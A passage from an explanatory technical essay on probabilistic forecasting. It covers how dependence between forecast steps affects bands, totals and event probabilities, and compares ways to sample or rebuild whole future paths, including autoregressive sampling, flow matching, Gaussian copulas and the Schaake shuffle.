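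Whether the extra width is needed depends on how the errors at different steps are related, which nobody has specified. If they are independent, the corrected band has 90.4% simultaneous coverage, almost exactly the target. If they move in lockstep, it has 99.17%, and the original intervals would have been enough. A variant by Zbyněk Šidák, valid for independent or jointly normal errors, uses 99.13% intervals and is barely narrower.

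The correction also requires quantiles that few models output. A 99.17% interval runs from the 0.0042 quantile to the 0.9958 quantile, beyond even Chronos-2's outermost levels of 0.01 and 0.99. For a model that outputs only deciles, most of the added width would come from an assumption about the shape of the tails.

Sample paths allow a narrower band if the steps move together. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a method that finds, for each path, the step where it is furthest from the centre of the forecast, measured in units of that step's spread. The method then chooses the multiple of the spread that 90% of the paths stay within and applies it at all steps. For the machine, this gives 1.645 standard deviations if the steps move in lockstep and 2.62 if they are independent. The band is only as accurate as the model, and they recommend checking its coverage on data the model has not seen.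 Conformal bands, covered later, instead set the width from the errors of whole past forecasts.

### Totals

Some limits apply to a sum. Suppose a reservoir can take 360 million cubic metres over the next four days, and the forecast inflow for each day is normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 10. The expected total is 320 under any copula, because means add up. The spread does depend on the copula. If ρ_ij is the correlation between days i and j, and ρ_ii = 1, then

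Var(total) = 10² × Σ_i Σ_j ρ_ij.

With independent days the sum of correlations is 4, and the standard deviation of the total is 20. If the correlation is 0.8 to the power of the lag (0.8 for neighbouring days, 0.64 for days two apart, 0.512 for the first and last), the sum is

4 + 2 × (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.64 + 0.512) = 12.384,

and the standard deviation is 35.2. In lockstep it is 40. Provided the total is also normal, the chance that the inflow exceeds 360 is 2.3% with independent days, 12.8% with the decaying correlation and 15.9% in lockstep. An operator who assumed independence when the second case was true would understate the risk more than fivefold.

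Adding up the four 0.95 quantiles gives 4 × 96.4, or about 386. This equals the 0.95 quantile of the total only if the four steps move in lockstep. The quantile of the total is 378 with the decaying correlation and 353 with independence. The essay *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* works through the same mistake with a company's monthly costs. Adding up the twelve months within each sample path and then taking quantiles of those totals gives a 50% interval of 1,760 to 2,145 for the year.

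Correcting weather forecasts for systematic errors can remove the dependence between variables, places and times. Weather centres run a physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions, so each run is a coherent future. They then correct the runs, often separately for each variable, place and lead time. Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, show forecasts for Berlin and Hamburg in which the raw runs were warm in both cities or cool in both. Samples from the separately corrected distributions gave better forecasts for each city but lost that link. The researchers point out that flood management and air traffic control need realistic weather across space and time, so they restore the link with a copula taken from the raw runs.

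### Which way independence errs

The most common way to fill in the missing copula is to assume that the steps are independent, because this needs no extra information. The chance of crossing the limit is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₂), where p_k is the chance of exceeding the limit at step k. But most physical quantities are persistent, meaning that high values tend to follow high values. For these quantities, assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate a probability, depending on the question.

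Treating the hours as independent overstates the chance of a crossing when high values tend to persist. In the table for the machine, persistence lowers the answer from the independent row towards the lockstep row, because the bad hours cluster into fewer, longer spells. Assuming independence can also understate the chance if high values tend to follow low ones, but this error is small when crossings are rare. For the machine, the true figure can be at most 3.2 percentage points above the independent one.

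The overstatement grows as the time steps shrink. If the machine's forecast had one-minute steps, each with the same 2.3% chance of being past the limit, assuming independence would give a 75% chance of a crossing in the hour. With ten-second steps, it would give 99.97% for the same machine. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, discuss this problem in robot navigation, where finer steps push the estimated collision probability of any path towards 1. They consider independence reasonable for hazards that change much faster than the robot moves, such as falling debris. It is not reasonable for a pillar whose position is fixed but uncertain, because a single unknown determines what happens along the entire path.

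Many motion planners add up the per-step probabilities, again using Boole's inequality. Frey, Steiner and How (2020), in *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling*, explain that the sum counts a trajectory several times if it stays in collision over several steps. With fine steps, a planner may therefore reject safe routes or find no acceptable route, but the sum can be too low when the steps are coarse, because a robot can cut through the corner of an obstacle between two checks. The machine's 27.3% is likewise an upper bound on the chance of a crossing at any of the twelve forecast times, and the temperature could still exceed 100 °C briefly between them.

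Assuming that steps are independent underestimates the risk of sustained events. If glucose has a mean of 90 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 10, each reading has a 2.3% chance of being below 70. With independent steps, the chance of a clinical episode (three such readings in a row) within the hour is about 0.01%. If all the readings move together, it is 2.3%, and if they move in blocks of three, it is 8.8%, several hundred times the independent figure. Perez-Diaz and colleagues also warn that assuming independence underestimates persistence and run lengths. A forecaster who accepts the assumption because it is cautious about single crossings would therefore miss nearly all the risk of a clinical episode.

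Assuming that steps are independent distorts totals in the same way as runs. When highs or lows persist, they add up instead of partly cancelling, so the assumption makes the total look more certain than it is.

### Which forecast is enough for which task

Perez-Diaz and colleagues work out what each of their six tasks needs:

| Task | Example | Enough on its own | What per-step distributions still need |
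|---|---|---|---|
| An interval for each step | Furnace temperature, minute by minute | Per-step quantiles or densities | Nothing |
| A band for the whole horizon | River discharge over a week | Sample paths | A dependence assumption, or a correction that widens the band |
| The probability of an event over the horizon | Losses above 5% over five trading days | Sample paths | A dependence assumption |
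| The time of a crossing or the length of a run | Vibration above a machine's safety limit | Sample paths | A dependence assumption |
| A total over a window | Demand in a holiday week | Per-step means for the expected total, sample paths for its distribution | A dependence assumption, for the distribution |
| Realistic scenarios | Passenger loads for stress-testing a metro | Sample paths | A dependence assumption |

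A point forecast can give the expected total, if it predicts means, and a single guess at the crossing time, but no probability for either. One can use past errors to build an interval around the forecast, but Perez-Diaz and colleagues caution that an interval with the right coverage does not provide the probability of an event.

Sample paths can still give wrong probabilities, because a model can generate paths with the wrong dependence between steps. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Toto 1.0, which samples its own paths, was about 14% worse at predicting the maximum over the horizon than a baseline that repeats the last season. Chronos-2, with a simple dependence model added to its quantiles, was 47% better than the baseline.

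## How are whole future paths sampled from a sequence model?

A network that predicts only the next value already defines a joint distribution. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole hour into one-step predictions,

p(y₁, …, y₁₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y₁₂ | x, y₁, …, y₁₁),

where x is the history. Each factor is the distribution of one reading given all the readings before it. The rule is exact and assumes nothing about how the steps depend on each other.

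Writing the joint distribution out in full is hopeless for most sequences. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction*, point out that a patient who is healthy, ill or dead at each of 100 time steps has more than 10⁴⁷ possible sequences. Drawing one path from the distribution is easy, though:

1. Run the network on the history to get the distribution of the next reading.
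2. Draw one value at random from that distribution.
3. Append the value to the history, as if the sensor had measured it.
4. Repeat until the path has twelve values, then go back to the real history and start the next path.

DeepAR uses *autoregressive sampling*, which draws each value in a path from a distribution that depends on the values already drawn. Suppose the network has learned that the next glucose reading, five minutes ahead, follows a normal distribution centred on the latest one, with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL. If the latest reading is 100, the first draw might be 94. The second draw then comes from a distribution centred on 94. A low draw lowers the distributions of the readings after it, so neighbouring values in a path stay close together. The standard deviation across paths grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 17.3 mg/dL after an hour (12 steps),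 although the network only predicts one step at a time.

### Reading answers off the paths

With 1,000 paths, most questions about the hour can be answered by counting. The probability of a path event is the share of paths in which it happens. In the example, about 57 of the 1,000 paths fall below 70 mg/dL at some point, so the chance of a low reading within the hour is about 6%. Treating the twelve steps as independent would give 16% from the same per-step distributions.

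The paths also give a 90% interval for when the limit is first crossed, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the paths' first crossing steps. Paths that never cross need a placeholder, such as step 13. Yang and colleagues also estimate conditional probabilities by counting paths. For example, one can take only the paths that are below 80 after fifteen minutes and find the share of them that are below 70 after half an hour.

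The simultaneous band that Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe takes one more calculation. Let c_h be the median of the paths at step h and s_h their standard deviation. The largest scaled deviation of path m is

D_m = max over h of |y_h⁽ᵐ⁾ − c_h| / s_h.

Let k be the 900th smallest of the 1,000 values of D_m. The band from c_h − k·s_h to c_h + k·s_h contains 90% of the paths from start to finish, because a path leaves the band at some step exactly when its D_m is greater than k. In the example, the spread is 10 at step 4 and 15 at step 9. A path with readings of 85 at step 4 and 78 at step 9 has scaled deviations of 1.5 and 1.47, so it comes closer to leaving the band at step 4, although 78 is the lower reading.

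Statisticians call this construction a *sup-t band*. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) uses it for confidence bands around differences in forecast skill, and takes k from the distribution of the largest of several correlated normal variables. *FARCH* (2026) applies the same idea to predictions of whole daily curves. It simulates next-day curves from a forecast mean and spread, using either random shocks from a formula or standardised errors from past days, and then scales them as above.

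For an upper band, *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) removes the simulated price paths with the highest values until only the chosen share remains, then takes the highest remaining price at each step. All the misses then fall above the band, as a one-sided limit requires. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, train a network to output a band directly by minimising the largest pinball loss over the steps of the forecast. They report good simultaneous coverage on average over their simulated series. This method needs no sampled paths, but it doesn't give the probability or timing of a crossing.

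### Continuing past the end of a block

Many current models predict a block of future steps in one run, 64 in the case of Chronos-Bolt. For a longer forecast, the user has to put something into the history in place of the readings that haven't happened yet. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe three methods:

- **Median feedback.** The software appends the median (or mean) forecast for the block and runs the model again. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt do this.
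- **Branching by quantile.** The software extends a separate copy of the history at each quantile level, as t0 does. Nine levels give nine copies, each with nine forecast quantiles per step. The software then reduces these 81 values to nine quantiles. Moirai 2.0 does this.
- **Random draws.** The software makes many copies and extends each with values drawn from the predicted distributions. Toto 1.0 does this.

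In the glucose example, suppose a model correctly predicts blocks of twelve readings from a latest reading of 100, and the user wants a second hour. The standard deviation is 17.3 at step 12 and should be 18.0 at step 13. With median feedback, the history for the second hour ends at exactly 100, as if someone had measured that value. The model therefore predicts a standard deviation of 5 for step 13, which would be correct if the reading at step 12 were known to be 100.

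| Values added to the history | Model runs for the second hour | 80% interval at step 13 | Share of outcomes inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 100 ± 6.4 | 28% |
| Nine deciles, one per copy | 9 | 100 ± 18.8 | 70% |
| Random draws | one per path | about 100 ± 23.1 | about 80% |

The variance at step 13 has two parts: the uncertainty about where the first hour ends, and the uncertainty added by the next step. Median feedback leaves out the first part, and the same happens at the start of every later block. The intervals therefore widen over the first hour, narrow sharply at step 13 and widen again. An alarm that uses the second hour's intervals would be most overconfident at the start of that hour. Because the median line is smooth, the network may also predict a calm series and narrow its intervals further.

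Branching keeps most of the uncertainty but loses the tails, because no copy starts the second hour below the first decile or above the ninth. Random draws keep all the uncertainty but need one model run per path for each block. In Adler and colleagues' tests on 256-step forecasts, random draws were better calibrated than branching, though still overconfident.

Random draws also cause a problem when the model outputs only a separate distribution for each step, because the software then draws the twelve values of a block independently. In the example, readings 11 and 12 would typically differ by 24 mg/dL instead of 5. The jagged values distort any path event within the block and become the history for the next block. The forecaster in the example uses only the latest reading, so its next interval is still right, but a real network uses many past readings and would get a history unlike any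 real trace. Adler and colleagues explain that this biases the later per-step distributions too. Predicting one step at a time removes the problem but requires far more rounds of feedback.

### How errors build up

Autoregressive models usually learn by *teacher forcing*, in which the network gets the true past values at each position in a training series and predicts the next one. This is a sound way to learn a joint distribution because, by the chain rule, the log-likelihood of a path is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its steps. If every one-step predictive distribution were correct, the sampled paths would follow the correct joint distribution.

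Neural networks make small errors, and sampling feeds those errors back in. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses the control engineering term "open loop" for this, because no measurement arrives during the forecast to correct a path that has gone wrong. Researchers call the gap between real training histories and generated ones *exposure bias*. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) separates this effect from the ordinary difficulty of forecasting far ahead by comparing a model that gets its own outputs with the same model given the true values at each block. When the model gets its own outputs, its error grows with the number of blocks.

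Some of these errors barely show up one step ahead. Suppose glucose keeps 95% of its distance from the wearer's average at each step, plus some noise, but the network has learned 90%. For a reading at the average, the next-step forecast is right, but twelve steps ahead the sampled paths are 18% too narrow. If the true chance of being below a limit at that step is 2.3%, only 0.7% of the paths will be below it. *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (2026), a study of simulated earthquake recordings, cites evidence that one-step error measures can miss this kind of accumulation.

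Errors in the other direction make paths drift. If a series grows by 1% per step and the network has learned 2%, a path is 13% too high after twelve steps and about 2.7 times the true value after a hundred. Baron and colleagues show a steadily rising series for which some autoregressive paths stop rising and others suddenly grow exponentially. They call this a snowballing error.

One remedy is to train on generated histories as well as real ones. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026), which is about weather models, reviews two versions. *Scheduled sampling* randomly replaces some of the real past values with the network's predictions during training. *Dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, collects the situations that the model's own predictions lead to, gets the right next step for each from an expert or simulator, and trains the model again. Both take a lot of computation when every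 step is a complete weather map.

In forecasting, nobody knows what would have followed a history that never happened. Scheduled sampling still uses the real next reading as the training target, even though that reading followed a different past, so the network learns to jump back towards a path it would not have access to in use. DAgger avoids this only if someone can supply the correct next reading for an invented history.

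### An early test: the Monte Carlo framework of 2024

Yang and colleagues tested how far one can trust probabilities counted from sampled sequences. Their network reads an image and then predicts a series of states one at a time, where each state is a category rather than a number. The framework estimates every probability and interval from repeated samples. They used recordings of people playing five Atari games, where the image is a screenshot and the sequence is the player's next actions. They also built a synthetic dataset of face photographs, in which the person's age determines their chances of being healthy, ill or dead at later times.

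With ordinary training, the network was good at ranking likely outcomes above unlikely ones, but its probabilities were too extreme, especially for the first few steps. In all cases but one, fewer than half of the 90% intervals for the time of an event, such as a death or the player's next score, contained the true time. The intervals were also about as wide for near events as for distant ones, when they should widen with time.

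Their remedy adds a penalty on the *logits*, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. Large scores produce extreme probabilities. The training loss becomes

Σ_i [ −log p(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1}) + λ_i ‖z_i‖ ],

where z_i is the vector of scores at step i, ‖z_i‖ is its length and λ_i is the strength of the penalty. Because early mistakes spread through the rest of the sequence, Yang and colleagues penalise only the beginning. In the game H.E.R.O., a penalty on the first six steps, or 0.2 seconds of play, improved calibration for about 150 steps.

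Coverage of the 90% intervals rose to between 69% and 92%, compared with at most 70% for training with no penalty or with an equal penalty at every step. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies also shrank on all six datasets. For example, it fell from 0.078 to 0.020 in the game Road Runner. But the error in the predicted time of the event was larger.

The synthetic dataset gives a stricter test because its true probabilities are known. On this dataset, the typical error of the estimated probabilities fell only from 0.185 to 0.172. So the penalty made the probabilities agree better with frequencies across many people, but the probability for an individual, which an alarm depends on, was still often far off.

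Forecasters of numerical series count events in the same way as this framework. Since 2024, developers have trained newer models by scoring the generated futures against what happened, instead of penalising confident one-step predictions. Some also generate all the steps of a block together so that there are fewer rounds of feedback.

### Drawing all the steps at once

A generator can turn a whole path of random noise, with one number for each future step, into a plausible future. A *diffusion* model does this with a network trained to remove noise that was added to real futures. The network runs repeatedly, removing a little more noise each time.

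*Flow matching* learns a direction of travel from noise to data. Yao and colleagues use it in PathFM, which Amazon researchers released in October 2026. In training, the software takes a real future Y, draws a noise path Z of the same shape, and picks a time t between 0 and 1. This is a position on the way from noise to data, unrelated to clock time. It then mixes the two,

X_t = (1 − t)·Z + t·Y,

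and trains the network v to predict the direction from noise to data by minimising

E ‖v(X_t, t, x) − (Y − Z)‖².

To generate a path, the software draws new noise Z, sets X = Z, and follows the predicted direction from t = 0 to t = 1. It can do this by applying the update X ← X + v(X, t, x)/10 ten times, with t increasing by 1/10 each time. The network receives all the future steps in X at every update, so the value at one step can influence the direction at the others, and this creates the dependence between steps in the finished path.

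Squared error works here because sampling takes many small updates. A single update would give the same result as a forecaster trained to predict the future directly with squared error, an average that no real future resembles. At t = 0, X is pure noise and contains no information about the future, so the best prediction is v = E[Y | x] − Z. One full-length update then gives Z + E[Y | x] − Z = E[Y | x], whatever the noise was. In the earlier example of a single dip to 60 at an unknown step, this average is the flat line at 87.5. With many small updates, X starts to lean towards a dip at one particular step, the next predicted direction reflects that, and the path ends up with one full dip.

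Generators of this kind also have a mismatch between training and sampling. *ReflexFlow* (2025) explains that a flow network trains on exact mixtures of noise and data, but during sampling its input is the result of its own earlier updates. Its errors therefore build up over these updates rather than over the steps of the forecast.

### PathFM: fewer updates and faster paths

Ten or more runs of a large network for every path would be slow, so Yao and colleagues trained a faster copy by *distillation*. They froze the original network as a teacher and divided the journey from t = 0 to t = 1 into 20 intervals. The copy, or student, predicts the directions for all the intervals in a group from one run, and the software moves X along their average:

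X_new = X + (t_end − t_start) · v̄.

The student needs one run per group, so one group of 20 takes one run and two groups of ten take two. For each training interval, Yao and colleagues calculate where the student's earlier predictions would have taken X, then use the teacher to compute the right direction from that point. This is the idea behind DAgger, and it works here because the teacher can compute a direction from any position. On a general forecasting benchmark, the student with one run was at least as accurate as the teacher with ten.

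In the last stage of training they add a per-step score, computed from eight generated paths for each history. For one future step with m sampled values x_i and outcome y, it is the *fair CRPS*,

(1/m) Σ_i |x_i − y| − 1/(2m(m − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} |x_i − x_j|.

The first term rewards samples close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread. The ordinary formula for a finite set of samples has m² in place of m(m − 1), so it rewards spread too little (only half as much with two samples) and encourages forecasts that are too narrow.

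Like any per-step score, the fair CRPS can't train a model to capture dependence between steps, so Yao and colleagues keep the distillation loss as well, which continues to guide the student toward the teacher's joint structure. They also tried scoring whole paths directly. Adding the energy score made no detectable difference, and adding scores for the mean and maximum over the horizon made the paths slightly worse.

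PathFM generates 32 paths of 288 steps from a history of 2,048 steps in 51.6 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre chip. With sixteen histories in a batch, it takes 13.5 milliseconds per history. Part of the speed comes from processing the history once and sharing the result among all the paths. Sampling one step at a time would need 9,216 draws for the same output, and the 288 draws within each path would have to run in sequence. On the same chip, Chronos-2 takes 21.8 milliseconds to output nine quantiles per step, and TimesFM-3, Google's model of August 2026, takes 160 milliseconds. Speed is no longer much of a reason to choose a quantile model for a five-minute alarm.

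For forecasts longer than one block, PathFM continues each path from its own generated values, as in the random-draw method. But it draws the values within a block from a joint distribution, so they don't have the jagged jumps of independent draws.

### A test on chaotic systems

Yao and colleagues tested long continuations on 135 chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting point grow until no forecast can follow the actual path. A good generator should track the real path for a while, then produce a different one that still looks like it came from the same system. The researchers trained a separate version of PathFM on simulated chaotic data. They compared it with PANDA, a model pretrained on such systems, and with versions of Chronos-1 and Chronos-2 that they had trained further on the same data.

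| Model | Long continuation uses | Error over 64 steps | Error over 512 steps | Distance from the system's real states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-1 | sampled paths | 24.80 | 47.24 | 0.411 |
| Chronos-2 | point forecasts | 21.07 | 40.07 | 9.686 |
| PANDA | point forecasts | 19.09 | 41.22 | 0.588 |
| PathFM, ten runs | sampled paths | 16.45 | 34.50 | 0.251 |
| PathFM, two runs | sampled paths | 16.69 | 34.97 | 0.316 |
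| Real data, held out | – | – | – | 0.047 |

The two error columns show a percentage error for point forecasts. The last column measures how much the states visited in a 4,096-step continuation differ from those the real system visits, in units of the system's standard deviation. Lower is better in all three. On the Lorenz system, whose path circles two lobes, PathFM's continuation kept circling both, while those of Chronos-2 and PANDA collapsed to the centre.

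The collapse happened partly because those two models continued from point forecasts, which soon become averages that a chaotic system never visits. Chronos-1 is older and less accurate, but it fed back samples and stayed much closer to the real states than Chronos-2. PathFM also beat Chronos-1, so its advantage doesn't come only from the feedback method. It also did better than the others on 30 systems that were absent from its training data. Its distance from the real states is still about five times that of real data, so a probability counted from very long paths would have a noticeable error.

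### Joint structure from per-location scores

FGN, a weather model from Google DeepMind, produces coherent futures even though its training loss scores each location separately. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss, the fair CRPS, which is computed from two samples at a time. It does not depend on how the weather in one place relates to the weather in another, so FGN's coherence seems at first to contradict the argument about copulas.

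FGN samples autoregressively in six-hour steps up to 15 days, and each step depends on the previous two weather states. At each step, the software draws 32 new random numbers and feeds them into the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The same numbers and learned rescaling rules apply at every point on the globe, and the 32 numbers are the only source of randomness in an output of 87 million values. Because the numbers are redrawn at each step, the dependence over time comes from feeding each state back in.

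Suppose the temperature forecast for each of two neighbouring cities is normal with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, and the model draws a single standard normal number z for both. It can output 15 + 3z for both cities, so that they are warm or cool together, or 15 + 3z for one and 15 − 3z for the other. The per-city score is the same either way. Sharing the noise makes it hard for the cities to vary independently, but it doesn't determine which of these two outputs the model produces.

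The rest of the network probably favours the right one. Neighbouring cities have similar weather and go through the same layers, so their forecasts tend to respond to z in the same way. Making them respond in opposite ways would take extra machinery. Alet and colleagues suggest that, under such tight limits, the easiest way to get every location right is to model how the locations depend on each other. They call this speculation and say it offers no guarantee. A separate model for each location could have perfect per-location scores but no spatial structure.

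There is good evidence that FGN's approach works. Its CRPS was better than that of GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, which learned the joint distribution of each weather map explicitly. The average improvement was 6.5% for single locations, 8.7% for averages over areas and 7.5% for maxima over areas. A smaller version of FGN beat GenCast on almost every measure without any training on multi-step forecasts. The full version was trained on sequences of up to eight steps, which helped somewhat. FGN needs only one network run per step and produces a 15-day path in just under a minute on one Google TPU, eight times faster than GenCast.

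Alet and colleagues use sampled paths to forecast tropical cyclones. They track each storm through 56 sampled futures and estimate the probability that its centre will be in a given one-degree cell at a given time as the share of futures in which it is there. The error in FGN's average track three days ahead was about the same as GenCast's two days ahead.

Shared noise can also create structure that isn't real. Some FGN humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal grid, and Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few. One of the networks they trained also produced some unstable forecasts, which they noticed in the average spectra of a year of validation forecasts. They retrained that network from a different random starting point.

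## Can paths be rebuilt from a model that outputs only quantiles?

Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and most other leading forecasters output quantiles for each step but don't specify the copula, which describes how the steps depend on each other. A user who needs paths can take a copula from another source, such as the past behaviour of the series, and combine it with the model's quantiles, as Sklar's theorem allows. Whether the paths move like real ones depends on how well the copula matches the real dependence between steps.

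### The recipe

The usual choice is a *Gaussian copula*, which gets its dependence from correlated normal numbers. Each path takes three operations:

1. Draw one standard normal number for each future step, with chosen correlations between the steps.
2. Turn each number into a rank between 0 and 1 with the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ.
3. Read off the value at that rank from the model's quantile curve for that step.

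Take the glucose readings 30 and 35 minutes ahead, with a correlation of 0.8. The software starts from two independent normal draws, say 1.0 and 0.5. It keeps the first and mixes the second with it:

z₂ = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1.

The weight 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²), which keeps the variance of z₂ at 1. The ranks are Φ(1.0) = 0.84 and Φ(1.1) = 0.86. Both fall between the 0.8 and 0.9 quantile levels, so linear interpolation between those two quantiles gives the values.

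| Step | Normal draw | Rank | 0.8 quantile | 0.9 quantile | Value in the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.0 | 0.84 | 112 | 120 | 115 |
| 35 minutes | 1.1 | 0.86 | 113 | 122 | 119 |

Without the correlation, the second draw would have stayed at 0.5, which has a rank of 0.69. If the 0.6 and 0.7 quantiles at 35 minutes are 102 and 107, the path would have gone from 115 to 107 instead of to 119.

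Each draw taken alone is standard normal, so its rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each step keeps the distribution that the model predicted. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* that only the hidden draws are Gaussian, so the predicted distributions can be skewed or have two humps. For the same reason, 0.8 is the correlation between the draws, and the correlation between the glucose values is generally different.

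When a model outputs only deciles, one rank in five falls below 0.1 or above 0.9, and its value has to be extrapolated in the tail.

### Correlations from the series itself

For twelve steps, the user has to choose 66 correlations. Baron and colleagues reduce them to one number ρ and set the correlation between steps i and j to

ρ^|i − j|.

The correlation ρ is estimated from the history, as the correlation between each value and the next. With ρ = 0.8, the correlation is 0.64 two steps apart and 0.09 eleven steps apart. The forecasting model runs once, and generating any number of paths then takes almost no extra computation.

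They tested this with three models (TimesFM, TiRex and the smallest Chronos-Bolt) on the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism collections, with hourly to yearly series and horizons of 4 to 48 steps. For each series they drew 10 paths with the copula and 10 by autoregressive sampling from the same model. They judged the dependence between steps with the variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of steps. The copula paths generally scored as well as the autoregressive ones or better. They often had a better CRPS at single steps too, especially far ahead on the daily M4 series. The copula leaves the model's direct forecasts unchanged, while autoregressive sampling lets early errors grow.

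On the daily M4 series, the copula method was 3.7 times faster for Chronos-Bolt, 72.4 times for TiRex and 100.4 times for TimesFM.

All three models predict many steps at once by design, but Baron and colleagues ran them one step at a time, so the result doesn't show that a copula beats a model designed for sampling. They also didn't score event probabilities, which ten paths can give only in steps of 10%.

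The correlation of past values is also an imperfect estimate of ρ. The copula should describe how the uncertainty at different steps is related once the history is known, and past correlation is only a proxy for that. Suppose each glucose reading equals the previous one plus independent noise, as in the earlier example where the latest reading was 100. The true correlation between steps i and j, for i before j, is √(i/j), which is 0.29 between the first and last of the twelve steps. The history of such a series gives a ρ close to 1, and with ρ = 0.99 the correlation between those two steps would be 0.90. The paths would then be too close to lockstep, and the estimated chance of a low in the next hour would lie between the lockstep figure of 4.2% and the true 5.7%. This error is unsafe because it understates the risk, but it is much smaller than the error from assuming independence.

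In practice the exact value of ρ seems to matter little. Choi and colleagues compared copulas on 14 tasks with several variables each, using Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. They gave every method the same values at every step and let it change only which values belonged to the same path. With 100 paths, the history-based temporal copula improved the variogram score across time by 21.6% over independence, and the CRPS of the highest value in the forecast by 24.6%. In a separate run of the same test, they replaced the estimated ρ with fixed values:

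| ρ | Improvement in the variogram score across time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.3% |
| 0.9 | 20.3% |
| 0.99 | 14.6% |
| Estimated from the history | 21.5% |

The difference between using 0.9 and using the estimate was within the statistical noise. Most of the benefit therefore comes from assuming that neighbouring steps stay close together. Choi and colleagues add that better scores don't show that they recovered the true copula or that using it would improve decisions.

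The same method can link variables as well as steps, for example the temperatures of two machines. Choi and colleagues estimated the correlations between variables from past data, which improved the variogram score across variables by 4.7% on average but worsened it on 3 of the 14 tasks.

### Borrowing ranks from real sequences

A user can also copy the order of values in real sequences, without using correlations. The *Schaake shuffle*, which Martyn Clark and colleagues introduced for weather forecasts in 2004, takes this order from past observations. Suppose a forecast has three equally likely values at 30 minutes (90, 100 and 110) and three at 35 minutes (85, 100 and 115), and the record contains three past evenings.

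| Past evening | Readings | Ranks among the three evenings | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, then 130 | middle, then highest | 100, then 115 |
| B | 95, then 90 | lowest, then lowest | 90, then 85 |
| C | 140, then 125 | highest, then middle | 110, then 100 |

Only the ranks of the past readings matter, so it doesn't matter that evening C was much higher than the forecast. Each step keeps its three forecast values, but the values now move together across steps the way the past readings did. The method can copy any pattern in the record, including swings that a correlation of ρ^|i − j| with a positive ρ can't produce.

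*Ensemble copula coupling*, which Schefzik and colleagues used to restore the link between Berlin and Hamburg, follows the same procedure but takes the ranks from a weather model's raw runs. They proposed it partly because the standard Schaake shuffle does not account for current conditions, whereas the raw runs start from today's atmosphere. The method assumes that the weather model gets the dependence right even when its temperatures are biased, and it can produce only as many paths as there were raw runs, often about 50. A quantile forecaster has no raw runs, so its user would need a second model that generates paths.

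A user without a second model can choose more carefully which past dates supply the ranks. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) takes them from dates on which the forecast resembled today's. For the glucose wearer, these could be hours that followed a large insulin dose. The method requires an archive of old forecasts with enough similar cases.

These methods share the same steps and differ only in where the reference ranks come from (*COBASE*, 2025). Comparisons have often found the Schaake shuffle and ensemble copula coupling about equally good (*Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, 2022). *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026) reports that no method is best everywhere, and that the quality of the dependence in the raw runs limits how well copying them works.

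Lakatos starts from ranks in past observations, then repeatedly swaps two ranks at a random weather station and keeps each swap that makes the forecasts for past days score better. On forecasts of wind speed and temperature in Germany two days ahead, this improved the variogram score by 5% to 8% over the strongest existing methods. It improved the energy score, which extends the CRPS to whole vectors of values, by only 1% to 2%. The test concerned dependence between places, although the method can also handle dependence between forecast steps.

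Short histories are a bigger problem for rank methods than for a single ρ, because every path needs its own stretch of the past. One of Choi and colleagues' tasks has 164 days of history and a 28-day horizon, enough for only five separate stretches. In that case their software uses overlapping stretches, which are nearly copies of each other. With 100 paths, their version of the Schaake shuffle came close to the Gaussian copula across all tasks. When they sampled 10 paths directly instead of reordering a fixed set of values, the shuffle's energy score was 1.5% worse than with independent steps.

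Even 50 past sequences give little information about extremes. The lowest of 50 ranks stands for the bottom 2% of outcomes, so we can't tell from these sequences whether the worst 0.5% tend to last for one reading or ten.

### Copulas that a network learns

With a fixed ρ or a random set of past days, the dependence does not change with the situation. *Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting* (Wen and Torkkola, 2019) instead uses a network to compute the correlations from the history and other inputs, such as planned promotions. The network first learns the quantile curves with the pinball loss. A second part then outputs a matrix that turns independent normal draws into correlated ones, and the rest of the procedure is the same. Training this part involves finding the rank of each actual outcome on its predicted quantile curve and adjusting the matrix to make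 the observed combinations of ranks more likely.

They tested the model on weekly demand for 180,000 Amazon products, up to 52 weeks ahead. For total demand over the coming weeks, they measured the pinball loss relative to a network that they had trained on such totals directly:

| Quantile of the total | With the learned copula | With independent weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
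| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.83 |

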